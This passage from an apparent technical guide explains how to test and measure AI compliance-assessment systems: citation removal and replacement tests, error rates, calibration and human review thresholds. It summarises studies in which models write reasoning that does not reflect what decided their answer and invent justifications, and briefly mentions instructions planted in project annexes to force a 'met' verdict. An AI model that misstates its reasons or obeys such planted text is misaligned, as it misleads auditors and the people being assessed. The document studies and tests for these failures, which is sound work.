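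### Four tests for a single verdict

An organisation can test a citation more directly by changing the evidence and watching the verdict. Let v be the verdict that the system gave, here "not met", and P(v) the probability that the model gives it. For every test,

> drop = P(v) with all passages − P(v) with the changed passages

| Test | Change | Expected drop if D produced the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
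| Remove | Delete D | Large |
| Replace | Make D report a published outside test from 11 May 2026 | Large |
| Keep only | Delete A, B and C | Near zero |
| Rename | Change the project's name everywhere | Near zero |

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines the removal test and applies it to a compliance assistant. A citation of paragraph 7 passes only if deleting that paragraph changes the determination.

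Suppose that P("not met") is .90 with all four passages, .30 without D and .88 without A. Then

> drop for D = .90 − .30 = .60
>
> drop for A = .90 − .88 = .02

D had a large effect on the verdict and A had almost none. A rationale that gave the broken promise in A as the reason for "not met" would therefore be misleading, even if every statement in it were true.

The replacement test is stricter because it gives the model evidence for a different verdict. If D were changed to report a recent, published outside test and P("not met") fell only from .90 to .80, something other than the evidence would be sustaining the verdict. The keep-only test shows whether D alone is enough to produce the verdict. Renaming tests for an influence that should not exist, as in the export-control study, where changing the partner university changed both models' answers.

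With an open model, software can read the probability of each verdict directly. Otherwise, the tester has to run each prompt many times and count the verdicts. With 100 runs per version, the standard error of the difference is about .04 for A and .05 for D, so a drop of .60 is clear but a drop of .02 could be chance. The model also has to write a new rationale in every run. If the old rationale stays in the prompt, the model can still read "11 May 2024" there and repeat its verdict after D is removed.

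### When removal shows nothing

Suppose the project's annual report repeats the entry in Annex 4, so that the model receives D twice. Deleting either copy leaves the other, and P("not met") might fall only from .90 to .89. Deleting both lowers it to .30. A tester who deletes one passage at a time will measure two drops of .01 and wrongly conclude that D had almost no effect on the verdict.

The remedy is to delete all the passages that support a given claim at the same time. The support checker can find them, since it already compares claims with passages. Near-copies are common in project files, so a test that skips this step will often misclassify faithful citations as unfaithful.

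A rule that counts missing evidence as failure causes the same mistake. With D deleted, a careful model sees no proof of an outside test and still answers "not met", so the drop is close to zero even if the model had read D correctly. Adding a third verdict, "not shown", makes the effect visible, because deleting D then changes the answer from "not met" to "not shown". The replacement test also works here, since substituting a recent, published test should change the answer to "met".

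### Many random removals

When there are many passages, testing every combination is impossible, because 20 passages already allow more than a million. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use a random sample of combinations instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a random half of the sources, on average, and delete the rest.
2. Measure the probability P that the model would still write the original statement.
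3. Repeat this with other random selections, usually 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit a simple equation that predicts P from the sources present.

The equation is

> ln(P / (1 − P)) ≈ b + sum of the weights of the sources present

The left side is the log-odds, which suits a sum better than a probability does because it has no upper or lower limit. The constant b is the prediction with no sources. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes the weights of unimportant sources to zero, since most statements depend on only a few sources. This keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas deleting one sentence at a time would have taken 98.

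Random removal also eases the problem of duplicates. In log-odds, .90 is 2.20 and .30 is −0.85, so the effect of D is 3.04. If D appears twice, each copy matters only when the other is absent, which happens in half the runs, so each gets a weight of about 1.52. Deleting single passages would have given both a value near zero. But with five copies, each matters in only one run out of 16 and gets a weight of 0.19, about the same as A's 0.20, so grouping the copies first is still better.

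ContextCite can also help find instructions planted in project documents, such as a sentence hidden in an annex that directs the model to answer "met". When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted similar instructions in other texts, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The method needs token probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold. It also keeps the earlier part of the response in place when it scores a statement, so if the verdict comes after a rationale, the old rationale can still affect the verdict's score. The tester should therefore put the verdict first or score the claims separately.

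### Replacement on a large scale

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied the replacement test to several hundred answers from each of six small open models. They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the new fact, its claim came from the passages, and if it repeated the old one, the claim came from its memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89–100% of these claims had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

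This test detects answers that ignore the passages, whereas Wallat and colleagues tested for citations that move to a passage without real support. Its result is therefore not a third estimate of what they measured.

The results depend strongly on how the tester makes the replacement. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. In a project file, the old date might survive in a file name or a table of contents. The rate for the same model also rose with the size of the change, from 4.6% when the new date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model is right to reject an absurd date, so the replacement should be plausible.

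Larger models may also detect the edit. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B output the false date along with the true one and a note that the source seemed wrong.

Answers from memory should be rarer for a project's private records, because a model is unlikely to have learned details such as the date in Annex 4 in training. Qwen2.5-7B drew 13.2% of its claims from memory when it could produce the fact without any passages, and 2.9% when it couldn't.

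But unlike a date, a verdict has only two or three possible values, and a model can always produce one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave fact-checking systems 300 claims with only unrelated passages. The systems could decline to give a verdict, but they still gave one on 7–14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have come from memory, since the claims were public. In compliance work, a leaning towards "yes" could also lead a model to a verdict that didn't come from the passage.

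Abbas and colleagues also compared ways to detect claims from the language model's memory without editing the passages. They measured how often each method ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Support check with an entailment model | 51% on average |
| Removal of single passages | 54–67%, depending on the model |
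| ContextCite, tested on one model | 51% |
| Probability of the disputed value with and without the passages | 79% on average |

The support check failed even though the cited passage now contradicted the claim. Removal did poorly mainly because of duplicates and because a model that has memorized the answer can give it with or without the passage. Even the best method was too unreliable to act on, since at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. It mostly detected which facts the model had memorized rather than which ones it had used. For 191 of the 220 facts that Qwen2.5-7B had already memorized, its answer followed the edited passage.

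### Does written reasoning show how the model decided?

The reasoning a model writes out before it answers doesn't always show what caused the answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* with 4,834 pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered "no". When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it often argued that places on different continents can't be compared this way, and wrongly answered "no" again.

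The team asked each question ten times. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points lower on one than on the other and the errors matched its general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Models trained to reason at length did much better, but a higher token limit didn't always help. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up reasons for some answers that it had declined to give with a limit of 1,024.

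A different wording might lead the model to use different facts, which would be an error rather than a rationalisation. That can't explain every case, because in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs the model used the same facts both times and changed only the argument. These questions came without documents, so the rates don't carry over to compliance, but a builder can use the same method by asking both "Does the project meet this requirement?" and "Does the project fail to meet this requirement?" If the model answers "no" to both, at least one of its rationales supports a wrong answer.

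Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that a language model's internal state often contains the answer before the written reasoning starts. They used the internal states of five small models, read just before the first word of reasoning, to predict which of two answers would follow. The predictions were almost perfect on questions about whether behaviour was socially acceptable, but much less accurate on logic puzzles, where written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most.

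Pushing the models' internal state towards the other answer often made them change their answer and invent facts to justify it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion no longer followed from it. The push had little effect on one model trained to reason at length.

If compliance questions behave the same way, reasoning should be most informative when the model has to work something out, such as the number of months between two dates, and least informative when it forms a general impression, such as whether a procedure is "appropriate".

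Reasoning models can also decide early. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues could often predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an outside tool. Changing the early signal behind these predictions reversed the decision in 7–79% of examples, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. An agent makes the same kind of decision when it chooses whether to open Annex 4, so the reason it gives for not opening the annex may not be the real one.

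Current models can also disregard evidence they have listed themselves. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict. On claims that human annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and in 18 of them its own list included evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 33 and 23. A judge may have good reasons to discount some evidence, so not all of these verdicts were necessarily rationalisations, but a balanced list does not prove that the model weighed both sides.

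### Is a checkable argument enough?

An auditor could reply that it doesn't matter whether the cited passage produced the verdict. Human auditors also form an early impression and look for evidence afterwards, and their reports are judged on the evidence. If D shows that the latest outside test is more than 12 months old, the requirement isn't met, however the model arrived at that answer.

This is right when the argument is complete and someone checks all of it, including the step from the claims to the verdict. Such a check is possible in the example because the requirement has three clear elements and one passage settles them. A reviewer can confirm the date in D and compare it with the assessment date without knowing anything about the model.

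However, many rationales leave out part of the argument. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to apply written rules to cases and compared their stated grounds with those the rules required. In one case, a model correctly rejected a claim but cited a missed deadline, overlooking a valid waiver, when the correct reason was that the policy didn't cover the claim. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete or inconsistent grounds. The true share is probably lower, because a human check found that the labelling software failed to recognise about a fifth of the complete justifications. The best of 17 automatic evaluators was barely better than chance at finding the gaps.

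The reply is weakest for requirements that call for judgment. If a rule demands "appropriate" oversight, a capable model can write a well-supported argument for "met" and another for "not met" from the same file. Checking either argument shows that its verdict is defensible, but not why the model chose it. If the project's name or country swayed the verdict, that won't appear in the rationale, and only a test such as renaming the project will reveal it. An applicant who appeals a rejection has good reason to ask for that test.

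A sound argument about one project is no evidence that the system is reliable on others. Its verdict might not change when Annex 4 is revised next year, and the model might not use annexes at all. To find out, an organisation needs to remove or replace the cited passages in a sample of its own cases and check whether the verdicts change. It needs to repeat these tests whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

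## How is the error rate measured and traced to a stage?

To find out how often a system is wrong, an organisation needs cases whose answers it already knows. Comparing the system's verdicts with those answers gives an error rate but doesn't show which stage caused the errors. A false pass looks the same whether the search missed annex entry D, the reranker dropped it or the language model misread it.

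### Building a test set

To build *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) drew passages at random from a collection of 4,876 on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. They then wrote 100 difficult questions that these passages answer, using wording as different from the passages as possible. This makes search hard, but every question has an answer in the collection. Auditors can't assume that a project's files contain the answer, so a compliance test set should start from real requirements and include projects whose files don't settle them.

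At least two experts, preferably three, should judge each case without seeing the system's verdict or each other's. They also mark the gold passages, which are the ones that contain the evidence. If the same evidence appears in both Annex 4 and the annual report, they need to mark both copies, or a search that finds only the report will count as a failure. If they find no evidence, they record that they have read the whole file.

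The test set should consist of whole projects that played no part in tuning the system. Holding back individual requirements isn't enough, because requirements for the same project share passages and a writing style. Roman and colleagues describe their whole dataset as test data because their method involves no training. But they wrote their worked examples after studying the system's errors on the same controls, so their final scores are probably too favourable.

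This overlap also means that a test set contains less information than its size suggests. If each project has m requirements and the errors within a project have a correlation of r, then

> effective number of cases = number of cases / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With ten projects, 24 requirements each and a correlation of 0.1, the 240 verdicts are worth about 73 independent ones.

### Two kinds of error

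A *confusion matrix* counts each combination of verdict and expert label. The published rates for Roman and colleagues' final system, with GPT-4 and passages of 800 characters, imply this one:

| | System: "met" | System: "not met" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts: met | 83 | 25 | 108 |
| Experts: not met | 11 | 64 | 75 |
| Total | 94 | 89 | 183 |

Three error rates follow from it:

> false pass rate = 11 / 75 = 14.7%
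>
> false fail rate = 25 / 108 = 23.1%
>
> share of passes that are false = 11 / 94 = 11.7%

The false pass rate is the chance that a failing control is judged "met". The share of false passes among "met" verdicts indicates how far a reader can trust that verdict. Both figures are based on only 11 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for the false pass rate runs from about 8% to 24%. Narrowing that interval to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 200 failing controls. Even a system with no false passes in 60 failing cases could have a true rate of up to 5%.

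The system agreed with the experts on 80.3% of the controls. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own share of "met" answers:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is (108 × 94 + 75 × 89) / 183² = 50.2%, so kappa is 0.60.

If the system gives a confidence with each verdict, the test set can also show whether it is *calibrated*, meaning that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose half the verdicts are given with 95% confidence and are right 80% of the time, and the other half are given with 70% confidence and are right 68% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.5 percentage points. A small gap doesn't make a system useful. If 60% of requirements are met, a program that always answers "met, 60%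 confident" is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish good projects from bad ones.

### When few requirements are met

Suppose an early-stage project meets only 24 of 240 requirements. The table compares a program that always answers "not met" with a system that does some real checking.

| Measure | Always "not met" | Working system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdicts | 216 (90%) | 206 (86%) |
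| Met requirements passed | 0 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Unmet requirements passed | 0 of 216 | 32 of 216 |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.49 |

The useless program has higher accuracy than the working system. The working system's false pass rate, 14.8%, is almost the same as that of Roman and colleagues' system. But 32 of its 54 passes (59%) are false, compared with 12% of theirs, because far fewer requirements were met. A vendor's claim that "88% of our passes are right" therefore doesn't carry over to projects that meet fewer requirements.

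### From the share of passes to the real rate

The share of requirements that a system marks as met usually differs from the share that projects actually meet. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

Suppose a funder's system returns "met" for 60% of 1,000 requirements. On cases with expert labels, it passed 95% of the met requirements and rejected 70% of the unmet ones. Then

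> real rate = (share passed + rejection rate − 1) / (pass rate + rejection rate − 1)
>
> = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65 = 46%

Projects meet about 462 of the 1,000 requirements, and the system passes 438 of those. It also passes 162 of the 538 unmet ones, so about 27% of its 600 passes are false. The correction doesn't identify which passes are false. With these error rates, the raw share of requirements passed is too high as an estimate of compliance when projects meet fewer than 86% of the requirements, and too low when they meet more.

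An ordinary confidence interval for 60% of 1,000 verdicts runs from 57% to 63% and misses the real rate entirely. Lee and colleagues' interval also allows for uncertainty in the two error rates. Let θ be the corrected rate, p the share passed among n verdicts, q₁ the pass rate measured on m₁ met cases, and q₀ the rejection rate measured on m₀ unmet cases. Then, approximately,

> variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

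With 100 labelled cases of each kind, the interval is 36% to 55%. Almost two-thirds of the variance comes from the rejection rate, so labelling more unmet cases helps most. Running the system on a million more requirements would reduce the margin only from about nine points to eight. Past audits are a good source of unmet cases. Choosing unmet cases from the system's own "not met" verdicts would make its rejection rate look too high.

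If the funder only wants to know the overall rate, it can use its experts' time better. Standard formulas give these margins for 200 expert labels:

| Design | 95% margin |
| --- | --- |
| 100 met and 100 unmet cases, used to correct 1,000 verdicts | ±9 points |
| 200 random cases, judged by experts alone | ±7 points |
| 200 random cases, combined with 1,000 verdicts | ±5.5 points |

At these error rates, ignoring the system gives a better estimate than correcting it. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven language models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. But the labels used for the correction can be reused for a later batch, even one with more or fewer met requirements, provided that the system's two error rates stay the same.

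The combined method, PPI++, uses the verdicts to adjust the experts' result:

> estimate = share met in the labelled sample + λ × (share passed in the other cases − share passed in the sample)

If the experts find that 46% of the sampled cases are met, and the system passed 62% of the sample but only 60% of the other cases, the sample was probably slightly better than average. With the best weight here, λ = 0.56, the estimate falls from 46% to about 45%.

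*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on whose answers it is marking. A language model marked biology answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The rates at which it passed correct answers and rejected wrong ones added up to 1.53 for Qwen but only 1.18 for Gemma. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but a correction that used the same error rates for both put it 21.8 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A funder could make the same mistake by assuming the same error rates for a large company's polished policies and a small charity's brief ones.

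Fiedler advises evaluators to publish the judge's error rates, say whether and how they corrected the result, describe the labelled cases, and explain what the confidence interval covers. If the error rates are poor or differ between the groups being compared, evaluators should make a weaker claim. The funder might write: "We estimate that projects meet 46% of the requirements (95% interval 36–55%). The system judged 60% to be met, and we corrected this figure using 100 met and 100 unmet cases."

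### Measuring each stage

Three measurements show where a system loses its correct verdicts. The first is how often the gold passages are among the candidates after first-stage retrieval. The second is how often they then reach the top-k. For the third, the tester puts the gold passages into the prompt by hand and counts the correct verdicts. Suppose the results are:

| Measurement | Success | Lost per 100 cases |
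| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold passages among the candidates | 85% | 15 |
| Gold passages in the top-k, if among the candidates | 90% | 8.5 |
| Correct verdict, given the gold passages | 90% | 7.7 |

> .85 × .90 × .90 = .69

Each stage fails in at most 15% of cases, but only 69% of cases get through all three. Perfect retrieval would raise this to 81%, while a perfect reranker or language model would raise it to 76.5%. With 100 test cases, the 69% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

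The share of correct verdicts will be higher than 69%, because a model can be right without the evidence. If it guesses correctly in half of the 23.5 cases that lack gold passages, about 81% of the verdicts will match the experts', but almost 12 of those matches will be lucky guesses.

In Butler and Butler's test, OpenAI's embedding model retrieved the gold passage for 52% of the 100 questions, yet the language models answered 76–77% correctly. They therefore answered at least 24 questions correctly without the gold passage. Butler and Butler suggest that other retrieved passages also contained the answer, which is another reason to mark every passage that does. The embedding model that came first, which their company sells, retrieved the gold passage for 86% of the questions, and the language models answered 93–95% correctly with it.

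The test with gold passages can reveal a weak language model, which better search won't fix. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that a model with seven billion parameters gave the exact answer to only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer unaided, even with the right passage in the prompt. More lenient scoring raised this to about 21%.

Giving the model only gold passages makes the task easier than it is in practice, because real prompts also contain near-misses such as B. The tester should therefore run a second version that keeps the usual top-k and replaces only the lowest-ranked passage with the gold one. If the model does worse than with gold passages alone, the other passages are causing the extra errors. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), increasing k continued to raise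 the share of prompts that contained the evidence, but answer quality peaked at a moderate k and then fell.

### Finding the cause of a single error

Automatic diagnosis usually runs a series of checks and attributes the error to the first stage that fails one, so the order of the checks can change which stage is blamed. Butler and Butler check for unsupported claims before they check the search. If the search misses D and the model outputs an invented test date, they record a hallucination, although they also found that poor search made hallucinations more common. *RAGExplorer* (2026) counts a search as successful if it finds at least 70% of the evidence. That is too lenient for compliance, because finding three of four necessary passages would count as success even if the missing one proved the breach.

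One error can also have several causes. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) note in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* that early errors often lead to later ones. In one of their examples, a question asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence. The search found both defendants' sentences, but the reranker scored one too low to pass it on. The model then named the defendant whose sentence it had received, although it should have declined to compare the two.

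A more reliable method is to repair one stage and run the case again. If adding D to the prompt corrects the verdict, the error occurred before the language model stage, and the search log shows whether D was a candidate. If the verdict is still wrong, the language model is at fault, though the search may have failed too.

Agents that search repeatedly are harder to diagnose, because one bad search changes all the later ones. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted errors at known steps of an agent's search and tried to locate them. For errors at the second step, a language model that read the record identified the right step in 49% of 51 failures, and a method based on repairing steps did so in 59%, a difference that could be chance. A simpler method, which checked how much of the evidence each step had covered, never identified the right step.

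### Why the model's answer can't measure the search

To avoid manual checking, Roman and colleagues counted a search as successful unless the language model answered "no evidence". This is circular because it uses the last stage to grade the first. The method counts a search as failed if it finds the relevant passage but the model overlooks it, and as successful if it misses that passage but the model accepts another one.

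With passages of 3,000 characters and a k of 3, the published scores imply that GPT-4 answered "no evidence" for about 85 of the 183 controls and Gemini Pro for about 21. The search's apparent success rate is therefore 54% with GPT-4 and 89% with Gemini Pro, even though the search doesn't depend on which model reads the results.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) contains examples of both errors. In a pilot run, the retrieved text contained the answer in a third of one commercial system's failures, but the system declined or answered wrongly. Google's Gemini declined only 4 of 3,000 questions, so its search would appear to have succeeded 99.9% of the time if only declined questions were counted as search failures.

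Checking the search independently needn't take long. Once experts have marked the gold passages, software can look for them in every search result and reuse the same marks to test any new search method or model.

### Combining expert and automatic labels

Expert labels are expensive, so evaluators often add labels from a language model. von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, built a statistical model that uses both and keeps the stages apart. For each case, it records whether the search found all the evidence (R), whether the system abstained (A) and whether its answer was correct (T). The joint probability follows the order of the pipeline:

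> P(R, A, T) = P(R) × P(A given R) × P(T given A and R)

The Bayesian method starts by treating every value of each probability as equally likely, then updates these estimates with the data. For example, if the search succeeds in 85 of 100 labelled cases, its estimated success rate is between about 77% and 91%. When a case lacks a label, the calculation averages over the label's possible values, so incomplete cases still contribute.

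The team also defined proper behaviour as abstaining when the search fails and answering correctly when it succeeds. A compliance system should therefore return "not shown" when it lacks the evidence and the right verdict when it has it. On one set of questions from Google searches, three language models answered nearly the same share of questions correctly, 23.9% to 24.3%, but behaved properly in 16.4%, 41.4% and 49.6% of cases. The model that reached 49.6% abstained much more often when the search failed.

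Accuracy was especially misleading on a fact-checking task with two possible answers. When the search failed and the models answered anyway, they were still right 81–94% of the time. They may have memorised the facts, which came from Wikipedia, but a model could also get a yes-or-no compliance verdict right by guessing.

Automatic labels made the estimates only slightly more precise in one test, which added 5,000 cases labelled by GPT-4o mini to 200 labelled by experts. The 95% interval narrowed from 12.5 to 11.5 points for the share of correct answers and from 9.4 to 8.0 for proper behaviour. If intervals narrow with the square root of the number of cases, roughly 35 to 75 more expert labels would have had the same effect. GPT-4o mini accepted 43% of the system's wrong answers in this test, and a more accurate judge would narrow the intervals further.

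If experts have time for only one label per case, what they should label depends on what they want to estimate. To estimate the share of correct answers, they should check the answers. To estimate how often the system behaves properly, they learn more by checking whether the search found the evidence. If the search failed, the system should have abstained, and software can detect whether it did. Someone has to check the answer as well only if the search succeeded and the system answered.

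The experiments used small open models and no reranker. In a compliance system, R could mean that all the gold passages reached the top-k, but separating search errors from reranking errors would require another variable.

### How far experts agree

All these measurements treat the experts' label as the truth, but experts disagree, as PACE's two security researchers did before they discussed their labels.

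Disagreement limits the score that even a perfect system can get. Suppose two experts each give the right yes-or-no answer with probability r, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

> agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

If two experts agree on 85% of cases, each expert's accuracy, r, is about 0.92. A perfect system would match either expert only 92% of the time, and a difference between scores of 91% and 93% would mean little. Taking the majority of three such experts, as AIReg-Bench takes the median of three, raises the limit to about 98%. Using a majority doesn't help if all three misread the requirement in the same way.

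In a master's thesis at the University of Washington, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) had Claude Haiku score 30 security controls for each of three invented organisations, from 0 (no evidence) to 5. Two people scored the same 90 controls without seeing the model's scores.

| Comparison | Agreement | What counts as agreement |
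| --- | --- | --- |
| One assessor with the other | 65 of 90 (72.2%) | The same score |
| Model with the assessors' average | 73 of 90 (81.1%) | Within half a point |

The second figure comes from an easier test, so although it is higher, it doesn't show that the model is more reliable than the assessors. If the assessors give 3 and 4, they disagree, but the model can agree with their average of 3.5 by answering either 3 or 4. Under that rule, each assessor would agree with the average on 88 of the 90 controls, since their scores differed by more than a point only twice. This comparison favours the assessors, because their own scores are part of the average.

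A fairer test is how often the model gave exactly the same score as one assessor. The thesis's counts put an upper limit on this rate. The assessors agreed on 65 controls, and Bhaladhare describes 15 of these on which the model differed, so it matched both assessors on at most 50. It could have matched just one of them on at most 25 more. The model therefore matched in at most 125 of 180 comparisons, or 69%, slightly below the 72.2% rate at which the assessors agreed with each other.

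Other features of the study make both figures hard to interpret. Bhaladhare knew both assessors and gave them the range of scores expected for each control, which may have brought their answers closer together. The list of evidence files suggests that the model received these ranges too. In the comparison for the best-run organisation, a bank, the model's scores are 29 fours and one five. A program that gave every control a 4 would have matched the assessors almost as well, and calculating kappa would have shown this. But the thesis's detailed log for the bank contains four scores of 1. Neither assessor gave any of the bank's controls less than 3, so using the logged scores could only lower the 81.1%.

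Two tests assess directly whether a model can replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one person at a time and compares that person and the model with the remaining raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people rate every case. It repeatedly draws three human labels per case, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement drops. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. If the human raters' agreement is 0.60 on a scale like kappa's, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement with the model included must stay above 0.56 by a statistically convincing margin.

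Language models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and in 95 when Omar and colleagues chose the best of five prompting methods for each model. Success depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes on one kind of requirement still needs testing on others. About 100 cases are often enough for a test, but each case needs labels from at least three people, and Bhaladhare had two.

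## When should a person review a verdict, and do citations help?

An organisation can let the system decide the cases it is likely to get right and pass the rest to a person. Two numbers describe such *selective automation*:

> coverage = cases the system decides / all cases
>
> error rate among decided cases = wrong verdicts among decided cases / decided cases

Suppose a system gives a confidence score with each of 1,000 verdicts, 100 of which are wrong. It decides a case only if the score reaches a threshold.

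| Threshold | Cases decided (coverage) | Wrong verdicts among them | Error rate | Cases for a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 (100%) | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 900 (90%) | 60 | 6.7% | 100 |
| 85% | 750 (75%) | 30 | 4.0% | 250 |
| 95% | 500 (50%) | 10 | 2.0% | 500 |

A stricter threshold lowers the error rate, but each further step buys less. The first 100 reviews cover 40 wrong verdicts, while the last 250 cover only 20. A review is worth its cost if

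> chance of error × share of errors that reviewers catch × cost of the error > cost of the review

If a review costs €50, reviewers catch half the errors they see and a false pass costs €5,000, a person should review every pass with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. If a false fail costs €500, the threshold for fails is 20%. Passes and fails therefore need different thresholds. Both calculations assume that the system's confidence is calibrated.

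### A triage system with a review band

In *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, Atri (2026) built a system in which a small embedding model scores how well a contract clause satisfies a rule. Clauses that score below a lower threshold count as non-compliant, those above an upper threshold count as compliant, and those in between go to a person. Atri tried a 20-by-20 grid of threshold pairs on one set of clauses and, among the pairs with an error rate of at most 2%, kept the one with the highest coverage. The table compares two versions of the model.

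| | Ordinary training | Extra weight on compliant clauses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage on new clauses | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| Error among decided clauses, tuning set | 0.17% | 0% |
| Error among decided clauses, new clauses | 1.15% | 3.18% |
| Error with one threshold and no review | 0.90% | 3.02% |

The second version exceeded the 2% limit when tested on new clauses, although it had made no errors on the tuning set. An organisation should therefore test its thresholds on cases it didn't use to choose them.

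The review band didn't reduce errors either, as Atri acknowledges. In the first version, wrong decisions alone made up 1.13% of all clauses (98.6% × 1.15%), more than the 0.90% error rate with a single threshold and no review. The two thresholds must have turned some correct decisions into wrong ones.

A limit on the overall error rate was also the wrong safeguard, because only about 0.6% of the clauses were compliant and a program that always answered "non-compliant" would have met the limit easily. The first version, which used a single threshold, found only 20% of the compliant clauses, and about three-quarters of the clauses it marked compliant were not. A separate error limit for clauses marked compliant would have revealed this.

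### Which signal should trigger a review?

Besides the model's confidence, a system can use a low sufficiency rating, a failed support check or disagreement between models to decide when a person should review a verdict. These signals would give different results for the false pass based on A, B and C in the four-passage example.

| Signal | Would it flag the false pass? |
| --- | --- |
| Low confidence | Probably not, since B looks like recent proof |
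| Low sufficiency | Yes, unless the rater also accepts B |
| Failed support check | No, since every claim follows from its cited passage |
| Disagreement between models | Only if another model notices who ran the test in B |

A system can measure confidence by asking the model for a number or by repeating the question many times and counting how often the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by members of a graduate computing course, with 50 runs per question. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs for 77% of the cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller comparison with GPT-4.1 mini, agreement between runs correlated with correctness at 0.31 and stated confidence at 0.21, but with only 50 questions, this difference could be chance.

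Agreement between runs worked better in a test at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, trained a model to check facts in 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written. They took the majority verdict of up to 50 runs and used the share of runs in the majority as the model's confidence. When confidence was 62% or less, people recruited online decided instead. The model was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences sent to them, and the majority of the human raters was right on 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

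Review helped here because people did better than the model on the cases that were hard for the model, even though they did worse on the whole set (80.6%). An organisation needs to check whether this is true of its own cases, because a signal used to choose cases for review can select difficult ones that people also get wrong.

### Four models and 2,850 checks

In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?*, Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2026) used disagreement to decide when a person should review a verdict. A workflow file tells GitHub's servers how to build and test a program. The researchers turned GitHub's documentation into 30 criteria, such as whether the file limits permissions, and had four small open models apply them to 95 files.

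| Agreement | Checks | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four models | 758 | 27% |
| Three of four | 1,104 | 39% |
| Split | 988 | 35% |

The models did not fully agree on almost three-quarters of the checks (2,092). Reviewing all of these would have saved little work, so Abrokwah and Ghaleb accepted a verdict if three models agreed on it and gave the 988 split cases to GPT-5, which settled 564 and left 424 unsettled.

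They manually examined 79 of the 424 to see why the models disagreed. The largest group of disagreements (23%) concerned the structure of jobs and the machines that run them. In another 19%, models required checks on user input, although many of the files accepted no input. Models also differed on whether every file needs a security scan. Many of these disagreements were about whether a criterion applied at all, so a system should decide that before judging whether the project complies.

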